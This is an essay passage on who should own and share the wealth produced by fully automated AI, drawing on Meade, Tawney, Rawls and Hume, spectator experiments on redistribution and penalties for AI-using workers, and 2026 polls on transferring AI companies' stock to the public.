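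Meade described a possible "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" in which a few enormously rich owners employ everyone else as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. Full automation would be worse for people without property, because robots could do the servants' work too.

Meade considered higher minimum wages, but expected them to reduce the number of jobs. He thought taxing the rich to support the poor would work better, though very high income taxes would discourage work and saving, and the rich would keep the power that comes with property. He therefore wanted a mixture of two other systems. In a property-owning democracy, private citizens would own capital in roughly equal amounts, and could dance, paint or play sports for each other as equals instead of serving rich patrons. In a socialist state, the government would own the capital and pay everyone an equal dividend.

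To spread ownership, Meade would tax people according to the total they had received in gifts and inheritances over their lives. A founder could reduce the tax by leaving shares to many people who had inherited little. At rates like those in one of Meade's illustrations, a single heir to 1,000 units would pay 80% and keep 200, while a hundred people who inherited 10 units each would pay 6% and keep 940 between them.

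Meade proposed an annual tax on wealth to pay off the national debt or buy assets for the state. He pointed out that a state can manage a lot of property without being rich. British public bodies managed about 42% of the country's real property, but they owed more than it was worth, so their net share was −14%. He also proposed better education, investment trusts for small savers, profit-sharing, and letting tenants buy public housing in installments.

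The last point of Meade's program was eugenic. He wanted people with low earning power to have fewer children relative to high earners, and proposed easier access to contraception and higher taxes on high earners without children. The other proposals don't depend on this one. It would also make no sense under full automation, because nobody would have earning power.

Meade's account of how fortunes grow shows why spreading ownership once might not be enough. The growth rate of a person's property is

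*S*(*E* + *VK*)/*K*

where *K* is the property, *V* its rate of return, *E* the person's earnings and *S* the fraction of income saved. Suppose two people each earn 10, save 10% of their income and get a 5% return. If one owns 10 and the other 1,000, the small property grows by 10.5% a year and the large one by only 0.6%. Without earnings, both grow by 0.5%, so the small owner never catches up, and someone who owns nothing can't even start. Wages help people without capital to acquire some, and under full automation something else would have to do this in every generation.

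### Many owners as a check on rulers

Jackson's *Property-Owning Democracy* traces the egalitarian version of the idea to republican writers of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, who favored commerce, and to socialist criticism of capitalism in the mid-twentieth century. Rawls took it up because he thought even a generous welfare state could leave a few people in control of the economy and much of politics.

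Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, explains Rawls's view that a long series of individual choices can make some people so poor that they have to accept whatever the rich and powerful offer. This is an answer to Nozick's example of the basketball fans. No fan does harm by paying 25 cents, but a society may still need to correct the combined effect of millions of such payments.

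A defender of large holdings could reply that only very rich people can stand up to a government. This concern is serious if the alternative is state ownership of every AI system, since the state's opponents might then have no machines of their own. But ten thousand independent owners could resist the state too, and a government would find it harder to make a private deal with all of them than with five. The argument supports having many owners, some with fairly large holdings, but not a handful with enormous ones.

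Citizens can share the income from property without sharing the power it gives. Meade expected specialists to invest people's savings through insurance companies and investment trusts. If ten million citizens own the medicine plant through one fund, the fund's manager decides what the plant makes. Their shares wouldn't protect them much unless they could influence the fund's decisions by voting or choose among several competing funds.

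### Would taking from the heir endanger everyone?

The best argument for leaving large holdings alone is that the same rules protect small ones. Few people could prove that every past owner of their home acquired it fairly. If the state may take the plant because the heir did nothing to earn it, it might next take a house that someone inherited from an aunt. Hume accepted that the rules sometimes leave a fortune with a miser or a bigot, because he thought everyone gains when the rules are reliable. Bentham added that secure expectations let people plan their lives. Full automation strengthens this argument, because a family that lost its savings couldn't work to replace them.

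But Hume accepted that property rules could change. He wrote that always protecting whoever currently holds a thing would be pernicious, because nobody could recover stolen goods, and that civil laws may modify the rules to suit each community. A state can also change the rules for large fortunes without changing them for small ones. An annual tax of 2% on wealth above 100 units would take 18 units of the heir's 100-unit income in the first year, and nothing from someone with 50 units of wealth.

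As with the seizure of existing plants, owners would doubt a promise never to repeat a single large levy. Meade thought they would believe it only if the levy had already taken as much as the state wanted, and a levy that large would be very hard to carry out. He therefore preferred gradual change through an annual tax, which owners can foresee.

But gradual change may be too slow. If the largest fortunes grow by 20% a year, a 2% tax barely slows them, and their owners may become powerful enough to repeal it. This is a reason to start early, while a modest tax can still make a difference.

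### Tawney on property without a function

The English economic historian R. H. Tawney, writing around 1920, thought it was pointless to attack or defend private property in general, because the term covers everything from a person's clothes to shares in a gold mine. He distinguished property that people use, such as a carpenter's tools or a peasant's field, from property that only entitles its owner to an income, such as mining royalties and city ground rents. People had defended property as a way to secure the fruits of labor, and Tawney argued that, by the same reasoning, it was wrong for owners to collect income from other people's labor.

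The heir's plant belongs in the same category as the royalties. Tawney asked what service an owner performs, and the heir performs none, but still collects 100 units a year. Tawney's complaint about owners taking from workers doesn't apply here, because nobody works at the plant.

Equal shares for every citizen would fail this test too. Tawney accepted that small investors have a good reason to want property, security in illness and old age, but he thought a pension or annuity could provide it without giving them profits or control. Meade would answer that a pension doesn't make people as independent as capital does. If security and independence count as functions, a citizen's modest share has a function and so does a small part of the heir's fortune, but the rest of that fortune is hard to defend this way.

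### Fair exchange when few people contribute

People often think economic justice means that those who help produce something should receive a fair share of it. An older essay in City Journal discusses whether this still works when production needs only a few workers. It compares General Motors, which had about 200,000 employees and earned $42,000 per employee, with the investment firm Blackstone, which had 2,200 and earned $490,000 per employee. The essay argues that people will continue to contribute in other ways, as massage therapists, personal trainers and physician's assistants.

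That may be true for a long time, especially where customers want a human being. Under full automation it would no longer be true of most people, so the principle would give them nothing. But it would also give an idle heir nothing, so it can't justify leaving the whole output to the owners.

People without work arguably still contribute by obeying the rules. The heir can keep the plant only because millions of patients don't storm it, and they could reasonably ask for a share in return. In Hume's terms this is a fair bargain, but only while the patients could cause trouble. Once robots can guard the plant, the heir no longer needs the patients' restraint. Kant's argument then helps the patients more, because it requires property law to be fair to everyone it binds, whether or not they have anything to offer.

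## How do people judge machine-made earnings in experiments?

Patients who think the heir's income is unfair may be unwilling to respect the heir's ownership of the medicine plant, whatever philosophers conclude. No experiment seems to have tested how people judge an owner like the heir, but researchers have tested how people judge earnings that come from luck, performance and risk, and how they treat workers who use AI.

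Much of this work uses the spectator experiment, in which an uninvolved person decides whether to redistribute real earnings between two others. Spectators have no money at stake, so self-interest can't explain their choices.

### Luck, performance and waste

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, used this method to compare Americans with Norwegians. They hired 1,334 people online to do small tasks for a $2 fee and a possible bonus. For each task, they paired the workers and provisionally gave one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. The spectators were 1,000 people from each country, roughly representative in age, gender and region. Each spectator saw one pair and could move some or all of the $6 to the other worker, and the researchers then paid the workers accordingly.

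Different spectators saw different versions. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the second, the more productive worker got it. The third also used a lottery, but giving the loser $1 took $2 from the winner, so an equal split left each worker with $2 and wasted the other $2. The workers hadn't known how much they could earn when they did the tasks, so spectators had no reason to think the prospect of $6 had made anyone work harder. The table gives the share of spectators who split the money equally.

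| Country | Lottery | Performance | Lottery, with waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.5% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Norway | 78.4% | 35.6% | 76.0% |

In both countries, people cared a lot about where the inequality came from and hardly at all about the waste. Almås and colleagues measured the inequality each spectator left by dividing the gap between the two payments by their total. Equal payments give 0, payments of $4 and $2 give 0.33, and payments of $6 and $0 give 1. Basing earnings on performance instead of a lottery raised this number by 0.195 in the United States and 0.152 in Norway. Over all three versions, Americans left an average inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. Nationality mattered more than politics. American conservatives left 0.51 and other Americans 0.40, while Norwegian conservatives left 0.32 and other Norwegians 0.19.

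The researchers also estimated how many people held each of three views of fairness. Egalitarians split the money equally even if one worker did better. Libertarians let the winner keep everything even after a lottery. Meritocrats split the money equally after a lottery but let the better worker keep more. Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, at 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians. The countries differed mainly in the other two groups. Libertarians made up 29.4% of Americans and 13.8% of Norwegians, while egalitarians made up 15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians.

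For the heir, an inheritance is much like a lottery win. If people judged it that way, most would split the plant's income equally, though nearly three in ten Americans would let the heir keep all of it. But the founder wanted the heir to have the plant, while nobody chooses who wins a lottery, so some people who would share out a lottery prize might hesitate to overrule the founder's choice. Almås and colleagues list parental wealth among the kinds of luck that researchers still need to study.

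The result about performance is also hard to apply to machines. Spectators knew which worker had produced more, but not how hard either had tried, so they may have been rewarding output or assuming that output reflected effort. The difference doesn't matter much with human workers, but the medicine plant produces a great deal without any effort.

People who are likely to run or own companies may judge differently from the public. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) gave 271 MBA students at Cornell University much the same choices. The students left an inequality of 0.43 when a coin flip decided the earnings and 0.61 when performance did. Pooled estimates from four representative American samples were 0.29 and 0.57, respectively. The difference after a coin flip is less certain because the students' figure wasn't statistically distinguishable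 from those of two of the four samples, including the one from Almås and colleagues.

The students differed more clearly in how they reacted to waste. When the loser received only 50 cents of each dollar the winner gave up, the students left 0.21 more inequality, compared with 0.01 among the Americans in the earlier study. Preuss and colleagues found nearly the same effect, 0.198, among undergraduate business students. An heir who argued that redistribution wastes money would probably persuade more people in a business school than in the general public.

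Many of the MBA students (44%) also fitted none of the three standard views (egalitarian, libertarian and meritocratic). The most common pattern among them was to share part of a lottery win but leave the winner ahead. Such people might want to tax an inheritance without taking all of it.

### Chosen risks and real entrepreneurs

Investors' luck differs from lottery winners' because investors chose to take a risk. In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen, Konow, Sørensen and Tungodden studied redistribution between people who had chosen between safe and risky options. Many participants cared only about whether people had started with the same opportunities, but most favored some redistribution after the results were known. Many also treated earnings gaps between lucky and unlucky risk-takers differently from gaps between people who had made different choices.

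The two investors described earlier each put 10 units into a risky venture, after which one gained 140 and the other lost 10. Someone who distinguishes between luck and choice might share the winnings between these two but give nothing to a third person who had kept the money instead of investing it. On this view, choosing a risk justifies part of an investor's gain and leaves the rest open to redistribution.

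Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen found a less tidy pattern in *Luck, Choice and Responsibility* (2015). Their spectators could compensate people for both avoidable and unavoidable bad luck. Some made help with unavoidable bad luck depend on whether the person had also taken an unrelated, avoidable risk. These spectators seem to have judged the person more than the cause of the loss.

Investors' earnings are easier to justify in these experiments than in real life, because every participant can afford the gamble. Outside the laboratory, someone without savings can't buy shares in an AI company, however willing they are to take risks. The findings give even less support to the heir's claim to the plant, since the heir didn't choose to take any risk to get it.

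*What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution*, that comes closer to actual owners. The spectators came from the richest and poorest fifths of Americans by income. They divided money between a real entrepreneur with an income above $100,000 and a real person earning less than $10,000, and the researchers varied what the spectators learned about each.

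Spectators transferred about 2 percentage points less of the entrepreneur's money if the entrepreneur worked more than ten hours a day, and almost 4 points less if the poor person worked fewer than six. Founding the company reduced the transfer by only 0.6 points, and holding more than 180 patents or employing more than 1,000 people made practically no difference. Large donations to charity made poor spectators transfer about 3 points less but didn't affect rich spectators.

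This is discouraging for the founder of the medicine plant, whose best claims are to have built something and made an invention possible. The implications for the heir are less clear. Long hours helped the entrepreneurs only a little, so an owner who doesn't work might not lose much. But the experiment compared long hours with shorter ones, and people may react much more strongly to an owner who does nothing.

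The reaction to the poor person's hours could matter even more under full automation. If people still think less of anyone who works short hours, they may be stingy with those whose work machines have taken over. Or they might make an exception when no work is available. The experiment can't show which, because its poor recipients lived in an economy with jobs.

### Less pay for the same product

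Most of the experiments that involve AI concern workers who use it. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest set, with 13 studies and 4,956 participants, and found that people pay workers less if the workers used AI. Earlier versions of the paper were *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (January 2025), with 10 studies and 3,346 participants, and *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), with 11 studies and 3,846 participants.

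In one of the studies, 303 people imagined running a small business and hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement. In the scenario, they had paid other designers $40 to $60 for about an hour's work. On average, they offered the new designer $47, but only $33 if the designer had asked to use an AI system, although the job would take an hour either way. In another study, people gave a salaried designer an average bonus of $31 if they heard nothing about AI and $16 if they knew the designer had used it.

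Kim and colleagues also tested this with real money. Gig workers wrote short posts to promote a coffee maker, and 140 other participants, acting as managers, each divided a $1 bonus among four of the workers. The researchers picked two of the four at random and told the manager that those two had used AI, whether or not they had. The supposed AI users got 35 cents between them and the other two got 65. In a second test, 505 managers each saw a single post and could award up to $5. They gave $2.28 on average if they thought the writer had used AI and $3.27 if they heard nothing about AI use. Since the researchers assigned the labels at random, differences in writing quality can't explain the gaps.

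In one of the hypothetical studies, participants imagined owning a business with five employees whose productivity had risen slightly. When told nothing about the cause, 79% wanted to raise the employees' pay, compared with 52% when the rise came mainly from AI tools that the employer had provided. An employer who has paid for the tools has a reasonable claim to part of the gain. But the participants were imagining their own business, so they may have found that claim more convincing than a spectator would.

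### Credit, effort or ability

People might pay AI users less because they think AI users deserve less. But an employer might instead expect to get AI-assisted work cheaply, or suspect that a designer who needs AI isn't very good.

Kim and colleagues tested the first explanation by asking participants how much credit the designer deserved. Participants gave AI users less credit, and in one study this statistically accounted for about $6 of an $11 gap in pay. This fits the idea that people base pay on desert, but participants answered the questions about credit after choosing the payment, so some may have been justifying a low offer they had made for another reason.

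The 2026 version traces the pay cut to beliefs that AI users made less effort and had less agency, meaning that they were less the source of the main creative or intellectual contribution. Workers who kept control of the central creative task recovered most of the lost pay. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that managers who hear only that someone used AI seem to assume that the person had less agency. The medicine plant's owner cannot recover credit this way, because the AI system does every task, including the central one.

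In a study of 471 people, participants offered a designer $48.60 for working alone, $35.30 for working with AI and $53.60 for working with another designer. Kim and colleagues conclude that people object to AI in particular, not to help in general. That is possible, but two designers would presumably both expect to be paid, so participants may have offered more to cover two people's time.

Doubts about ability probably play some part too. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers who had been evaluated themselves ranked 20 real profiles of other workers. Each profile showed the worker's accuracy in an earlier job and how much they had relied on AI. Participants earned more if they correctly predicted who would do well in the next job, and they ranked people lower for relying more on AI. Because they were predicting performance, their rankings don't show that they thought AI users deserved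 less.

In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) ruled out most of these practical reasons by testing whether people would pay to destroy AI users' earnings. Workers counted emojis in five pictures and earned a £1 bonus if they got all five right. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Another 491 people in the UK then received 40 pence each and could keep it or spend some of it to reduce a worker's bonus. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence, which nobody received.

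On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to the model. This rose to 14% for workers who had used the model once, 25% for three times and 36% for every time. It is striking that participants paid anything to do this, since the researchers had supplied the button and workers broke no rule by using it. But destroying 36 pence cost only about 7 pence, and half the participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus even when the worker had relied on the model completely.

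Niszczota and Grützner think participants were enforcing a norm that rewards should match effort. In support of this, participants who rated AI users as lazier also destroyed more of those users' money. Punishment rose as workers relied more on a language model, but it rose less among participants who regularly used such models themselves, so the reaction could fade as AI becomes more common. But people who dislike AI may avoid using it, in which case more experience wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

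Rules seem to limit how far people act on these judgments. In another study by Kim and colleagues, a web designer's usual bonus was $100. The belief that a designer who used AI deserved less credit led people to cut the bonus by about $27 when it was only customary and by about $17 when the designer's contract guaranteed it. People may likewise think the heir doesn't deserve the plant's income but hesitate to take it because it legally belongs to the heir.

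### Income gaps that come from AI

Fewer studies cover inequality between people when AI is the cause. In Vesely and Amaris (2025), *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, 750 participants chose the income distributions they preferred in several scenarios. In some scenarios, AI could have caused the initial differences in income, and participants preferred somewhat more equal distributions in these than in the others. Vesely and Amaris describe this shift as "not dramatic" and don't think it would justify fundamentally changing redistributive policies by itself.

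This reaction seems much milder than reactions to individual AI users. One possible reason is that a worker who presses a button appears to be avoiding a task that others had to do, while with an income gap there is no particular person to blame. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, though, because participants in this study stated preferences about distributions and didn't set anyone's pay.

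The type of work may also matter. Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*, presented a design to test this but no results. Workers either count the zeros in a grid of numbers or write a very short children's story about a space adventure. Only some can use a chatbot, and either people or an AI system judges the stories, which makes six versions in all. The better worker in each pair provisionally gets €6 and the other gets nothing, as in the experiment with Americans and Norwegians. The spectator learns who did better and, if the workers had a chatbot, who relied on it more.

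Campigotto and colleagues expect AI to make no difference to how spectators redistribute after routine work, because spectators may see it as a useful tool. They expect spectators to redistribute more after creative work, where using AI may look like cheating, and more still when an AI system judges the stories. An average over all pairs could hide part of this effect, because the same spectator might take money from a winner who relied on AI more than the loser did, but leave the winner with all €6 if the loser relied on it more.

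People may also react less strongly when a machine decides what they earn. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 workers did repeated tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or a mix of both. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40% without reducing the workers' motivation or sense of fairness. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional response to being judged by AI. If the same is true of prices, patients might resent the heir less when the plant's AI system sets the price of the medicine, even though the heir still gets the money.

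### Testing owners instead of workers

The main limitation of these studies is that almost all of them concern workers who use AI, while the heir lives off a machine that needs no workers. People might judge the heir more harshly than those workers, since punishment in the emoji study rose with every use of the model, and the heir does even less than a worker who reads the instructions and presses the button. But nobody expected the heir to make the medicine by hand, so the heir may not look like someone who cheated at a task. People are also used to owners collecting rent and dividends.

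A spectator experiment could test this directly. Suppose a program transcribes a batch of receipts and the result is worth $6. One participant owns the program and provisionally gets the $6, and a second participant gets nothing. Neither does any of the transcribing. Spectators then decide how to divide the money, and the researchers vary only how the first participant came to own the program:

- The owner spent an hour building it.
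- The owner bought it with money earned in an earlier task.
- The owner gave up a safe payment for a chance to win it.
- The owner received it in a free lottery.
- Another participant built it and gave it to the owner.

Two more versions would connect the results to the existing studies. In one, the first participant would transcribe the receipts by hand, and in the other, the participant would do so with the program's help.

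If spectators care mainly about desert, they should take more from the owner who was given the program than from the one who built it. Spectators who agree with Nozick should treat these two the same, since the builder was free to give the program away. Comparing the gift with the free lottery would show whether spectators respect the giver's wishes. If they take the same large share in every version, including from the builder, they may think that what a machine makes should belong to everyone.

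The researchers should also vary whether the second participant can earn money some other way. In half of the pairs, this person could do other paid tasks, while in the other half, programs would already be doing all of them. Without this comparison, the experiment would measure only what people think about owners in an economy that still has jobs.

Separating the income from the machine would also help. The program could run for six rounds and earn $1 in each. Some spectators would be allowed to redistribute only the dollars, while others could transfer the program itself. People may well be willing to tax an owner's income but not to take away the asset that produces it, and an experiment that only redistributes money can't reveal that difference.

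The experiment would need about 320 spectators per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in the measure of inequality. This assumes a standard deviation of 0.45, which is plausible when most people either split the money equally or leave it alone. Seven versions would require about 2,240 people, or 4,480 if the researchers also vary whether the second participant can work.

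Even then, letting a stranger keep $6 is very different from letting one family keep an industry. The researchers could bring the experiment a little closer to the second case by giving one participant 50 programs that replace 50 other people. The owner would then start with $300 and the others with nothing, and spectators who had let an owner keep $6 might decide differently.

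## Does the public want AI wealth shared?

*Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, July 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans polled would require AI firms to transfer half of their stock to a public fund. That share is surprisingly high, given that only 15% of American spectators split money equally between two workers when one had outperformed the other. Either many people see AI wealth as more like a lottery prize than pay for good work, or they answer polls less carefully than they divide real money.

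### Half the stock

The number comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19. A random half read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of these 849 people, 21% strongly supported the idea, 48% somewhat supported it, 20% somewhat opposed it and 12% strongly opposed it. The other 841 read the same question with Bernie Sanders named as the senator, and 64% of them supported the proposal. According to Fortune (2026), Sanders's actual bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock, payable in shares.

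In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the transfer when the question didn't name Sanders. When it did, Republican support was 48%. The overall drop of five points could be chance, since the margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample and therefore about 5.6 for the difference between two halves. The Republican drop is larger but comes from fewer people. Support among adults under 30 also fell, from 81% to 69%, even though Sanders is popular with young people, which shows how noisy the results for smaller groups are.

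The question made it easy to say yes. It had no "don't know" option, and the most common answer was the mild "somewhat support". Neither version mentioned a downside, such as losses for pension funds that hold the shares or less investment in future AI companies. In the published questionnaire, the question follows others about AI-made weapons, cyberattacks and job loss, which may have made some people more willing to be tough on the companies.

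Still, people don't seem to support the transfer just to punish AI companies. In the same survey, only 37% said these companies do more harm than good. If the two halves of the sample were alike, at least 32% of Americans support taking half the stock but don't think the companies do more harm than good.

### Sharing the money, but through work

Other polls also show that people want AI wealth shared, but they disagree about how. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, a national survey from the summer of 2026, 75% of Democrats, 62% of Republicans and 57% of independents wanted everyone to receive a direct financial benefit. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned toward public ownership stakes, share transfers and spending on retraining and AI safety.

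Support looks lower when people pick policies from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 adults to tick every policy they wanted the government to adopt. A tax on AI to fund a dividend came first, but only 39.9% ticked it. People who leave a box empty may be indifferent rather than opposed, so this doesn't contradict the 69%. But it does suggest that many people who say yes to sharing wouldn't have asked for it themselves.

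Support also depends on what the money pays for. In July, the progressive polling group Data for Progress reported that 74% of voters would tax AI companies to fund job training for displaced workers, and 74% would do so to create jobs. Support was 70% if the tax paid for more unemployment insurance and 59% if it paid for a basic income.

The same preference for work appears in the one poll here that comes close to the world of the medicine plant. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that a plurality wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the machines, and even more wanted the profits shared. Trump voters were somewhat more favorable to private ownership, but even they chose broad sharing more often. Yet few respondents thought being free to pursue their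 own interests would be a good thing. Even among younger people and nonvoters, the share was below 30%. Respondents overall preferred a government jobs guarantee to a basic income.

These answers are in some tension. If machines can do nearly everything, a guaranteed job adds almost nothing to output, and its wage is a basic income paid only to people who show up for work. Respondents seem to want an equal share of what the machines make and to feel that they earned it.

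InvestmentNews' *Most Americans want retail investors to share in AI gains* (2026) reports that in a poll from the end of August, 67% of more than 2,000 adults wanted anyone who wishes to invest in AI's growth to be able to. The poll's sponsor, DealMaker, sells technology for retail investing. This idea is much milder than the other proposals here, and a person could agree with it and oppose all of them.

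### Questions that mention a drawback

Support for sharing mostly persists after people read a short counterargument. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by CSAIP, a group that works to spread the gains from AI, describes a survey on 79 economic policies. Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to choose a side. More respondents supported than opposed 61 of the policies, and a dozen led by at least 40 points (at least 70% to 30%). Training and other labor-market policies did significantly better than taxes or new forms of ownership. A real campaign against a stock transfer would be a harder test than the sentence or so of opposition that respondents read.

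Blue Rose Research has also asked people whether the government should put its effort into helping workers who lose their jobs to AI or into giving American tech companies incentives to keep innovating and outcompete the rest of the world. According to Gizmodo, nearly 60% chose helping workers. That is a real trade-off, but respondents weren't asked to give up anything of their own, such as part of their retirement savings.

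Answers to questions about ownership depend heavily on the wording. In Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025), 56% of voters disapproved of the federal government taking a significant stake in a private company. But The Washington Times (2025) reported a survey from the same month in which most people thought the government should have a stake in national-security firms that receive taxpayer support.

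| Proposal in the question | Date | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government takes a significant stake in a private company | August 2025 | 23% |
| The government has a stake in national-security firms that get taxpayer support | August 2025 | 62% |
| AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the public | June 2026 | 69% |
| The same transfer, with Sanders named | June 2026 | 64% |

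People may find public ownership fairer if the public has already paid for something. That would support the argument that AI companies owe a return to the people whose writing they used. "A fund owned by the American public" also sounds friendlier than "the federal government", although the government would presumably have to set it up. But the polls also differed in their samples, dates and the companies they covered, so we can't tell from the table which of these differences matters.

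### Changing people's minds about fairness

Experiments are better suited to this, because researchers can change one thing at a time. The main experiments on automation and policy are from 2024 or earlier, so the levels of support they found are out of date, but they can still show which kinds of information change people's views.

In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US how fair it was for a firm to introduce a labor-saving technology. One group read only about lost jobs and wages. A second read that there would be some job gains, some losses and possibly lower prices. A third saw tables with numbers for jobs, wages and prices. Both groups that learned of benefits thought the decision was fairer than the first group did. The second group thought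 it fairest, perhaps because they imagined larger benefits than the tables showed.

Price mattered most, and people were much more likely to call the decision fair if the technology cut prices by 20% to 50%. Whether the firm made cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines made no difference, so the heir could probably improve the medicine plant's reputation by charging less. But the information had no discernible effect on which policies people wanted, including basic income and a tax on automation. Retraining was the most popular policy in all three groups.

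This is good evidence that people can change their minds about fairness without changing their views on policy. It is weaker evidence about unearned wealth, because the question was whether the firm acted fairly in automating, not whether its owners deserved the profits.

Magistro and colleagues describe two older experiments that had different results. In 2021, Jeffrey found that politicized language about automation made people more likely to think the resulting inequality would be unfair, which in turn raised support for redistribution. In 2022, Ladreit found that giving people information about automation made them think firms were more justified in automating, but didn't change their views on redistribution. The results may differ because political language includes ideas about what to do about the unfairness.

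*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on political language with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

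All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, which included minimum wages, a universal income and higher unemployment benefits. So pessimism about AI can't fully explain the increase. Support for taxing robots depended more on the message, and was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing a core task from their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This may help explain why the stock transfer is so popular. People who worry about AI seem to look for remedies aimed at the technology and its makers, such as a bill that takes shares from AI companies.

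### Why stated support may not lead to redistribution

Saying yes to a pollster takes little effort. To measure how much this matters, Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of real Change.org petitions that called for promoting AI, protecting workers from it, or both. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did. Signing meant leaving the survey and supporting the petition publicly, so 3% probably underestimates how many people sincerely cared. People who read an optimistic or balanced political statement were about 3 points less willing to sign.

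Voters also have other priorities. Just 6% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone can want AI companies to share their stock and still vote based on grocery prices. The petition data do distinguish stated support from action, but nobody has run the same test on a stock transfer.

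Another possible explanation is that some workers expect AI to make them richer. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds in surveys and experiments from Western Europe that workers whose occupations are more exposed to AI support redistribution less and view the mainstream right more favorably. It suggests that these workers expect the gains in productivity and pay to outweigh the risk to their jobs.

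The American evidence fits this only partly. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. But people with postgraduate degrees were almost 10 points more likely to be worried than those with a high school education or less, although their work tends to overlap more with what AI can do. Daily users may also have been optimists before they started using AI.

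Even if exposed workers expect to gain from AI, they could still support the stock transfer. Ordinary redistribution may raise a well-paid programmer's taxes, while Sanders's bill takes shares from a few companies in which the programmer probably owns little stock. Verasight found roughly equal support for the transfer across levels of education and income, which is consistent with this explanation. The European result also may not last, because nobody could expect AI to raise their wages under full automation.

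People may also want AI wealth shared but distrust whoever would do the sharing. In Anthropic's survey, only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, compared with 43% for independent experts and 15% for AI companies. Distrust of companies may instead increase support for sharing. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country and 47% named big government, a reversal since 2019.

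Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do. Democrats still support the transfer most, which suggests that distrust of government isn't the main obstacle. But they may distrust the current administration without objecting to a public fund in general. No poll here randomly varied who would run the fund, so the polls can't show how much distrust affects support.

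Finally, people may think a fortune is unearned without wanting the state to take it, or think the founder earned every share and still want to tax those shares to pay for hospitals. In a December 2025 survey, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 64% of Americans thought the country was rigged for the elite, while 26% thought it was mostly fair to people who work hard. Only 41% of Trump voters said it was rigged, but 59% of Republicans later supported the stock transfer. The two groups aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that some people support the transfer without thinking the system is rigged.

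Magistro and colleagues come closest to separating these two judgments, but they didn't ask about owners' wealth, and the polls on sharing didn't ask whether the owners had earned it. A better poll would first ask each person whether AI companies' owners deserve their wealth, then propose the same 50% transfer, with either a federal agency or a board of independent experts, chosen at random, managing the fund. A random half of the questions could add that the transfer would cut the average retirement account by 2%. If support were 69% with the experts and 50% with the agency, distrust of government would account for the 19-point difference. If people who thought the wealth undeserved were no more likely than everyone else to support the transfer, views about desert would explain little of that support.

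## Can property last if people think it unearned?

Whether the owners of AI lose anything when public opinion turns against them depends on what keeps unequal property in place. One account holds that such property lasts only while enough people accept a justification for it, and another that it lasts while those who want to overturn it are too weak to do so. The two accounts have often led to similar predictions, because workers who resented an arrangement could usually disrupt it too. Under full automation the predictions differ, because patients, for example, might resent the heir to the medicine plant more than any tenant resented a landlord and still be unable to do anything about it.

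### Acceptance and force

Piketty takes the first view in *Capital and Ideology* (2019), arguing that every society has to justify its inequalities or its whole political and social order may collapse. According to Zevin's critical review of the book, *A Proudhon for Postmoderns*, Piketty no longer credits wars and other violent shocks with reducing inequality, and instead credits changes in what people believe. If Piketty is right, the property of people who own AI capital is insecure, because they can no longer justify it by their work.

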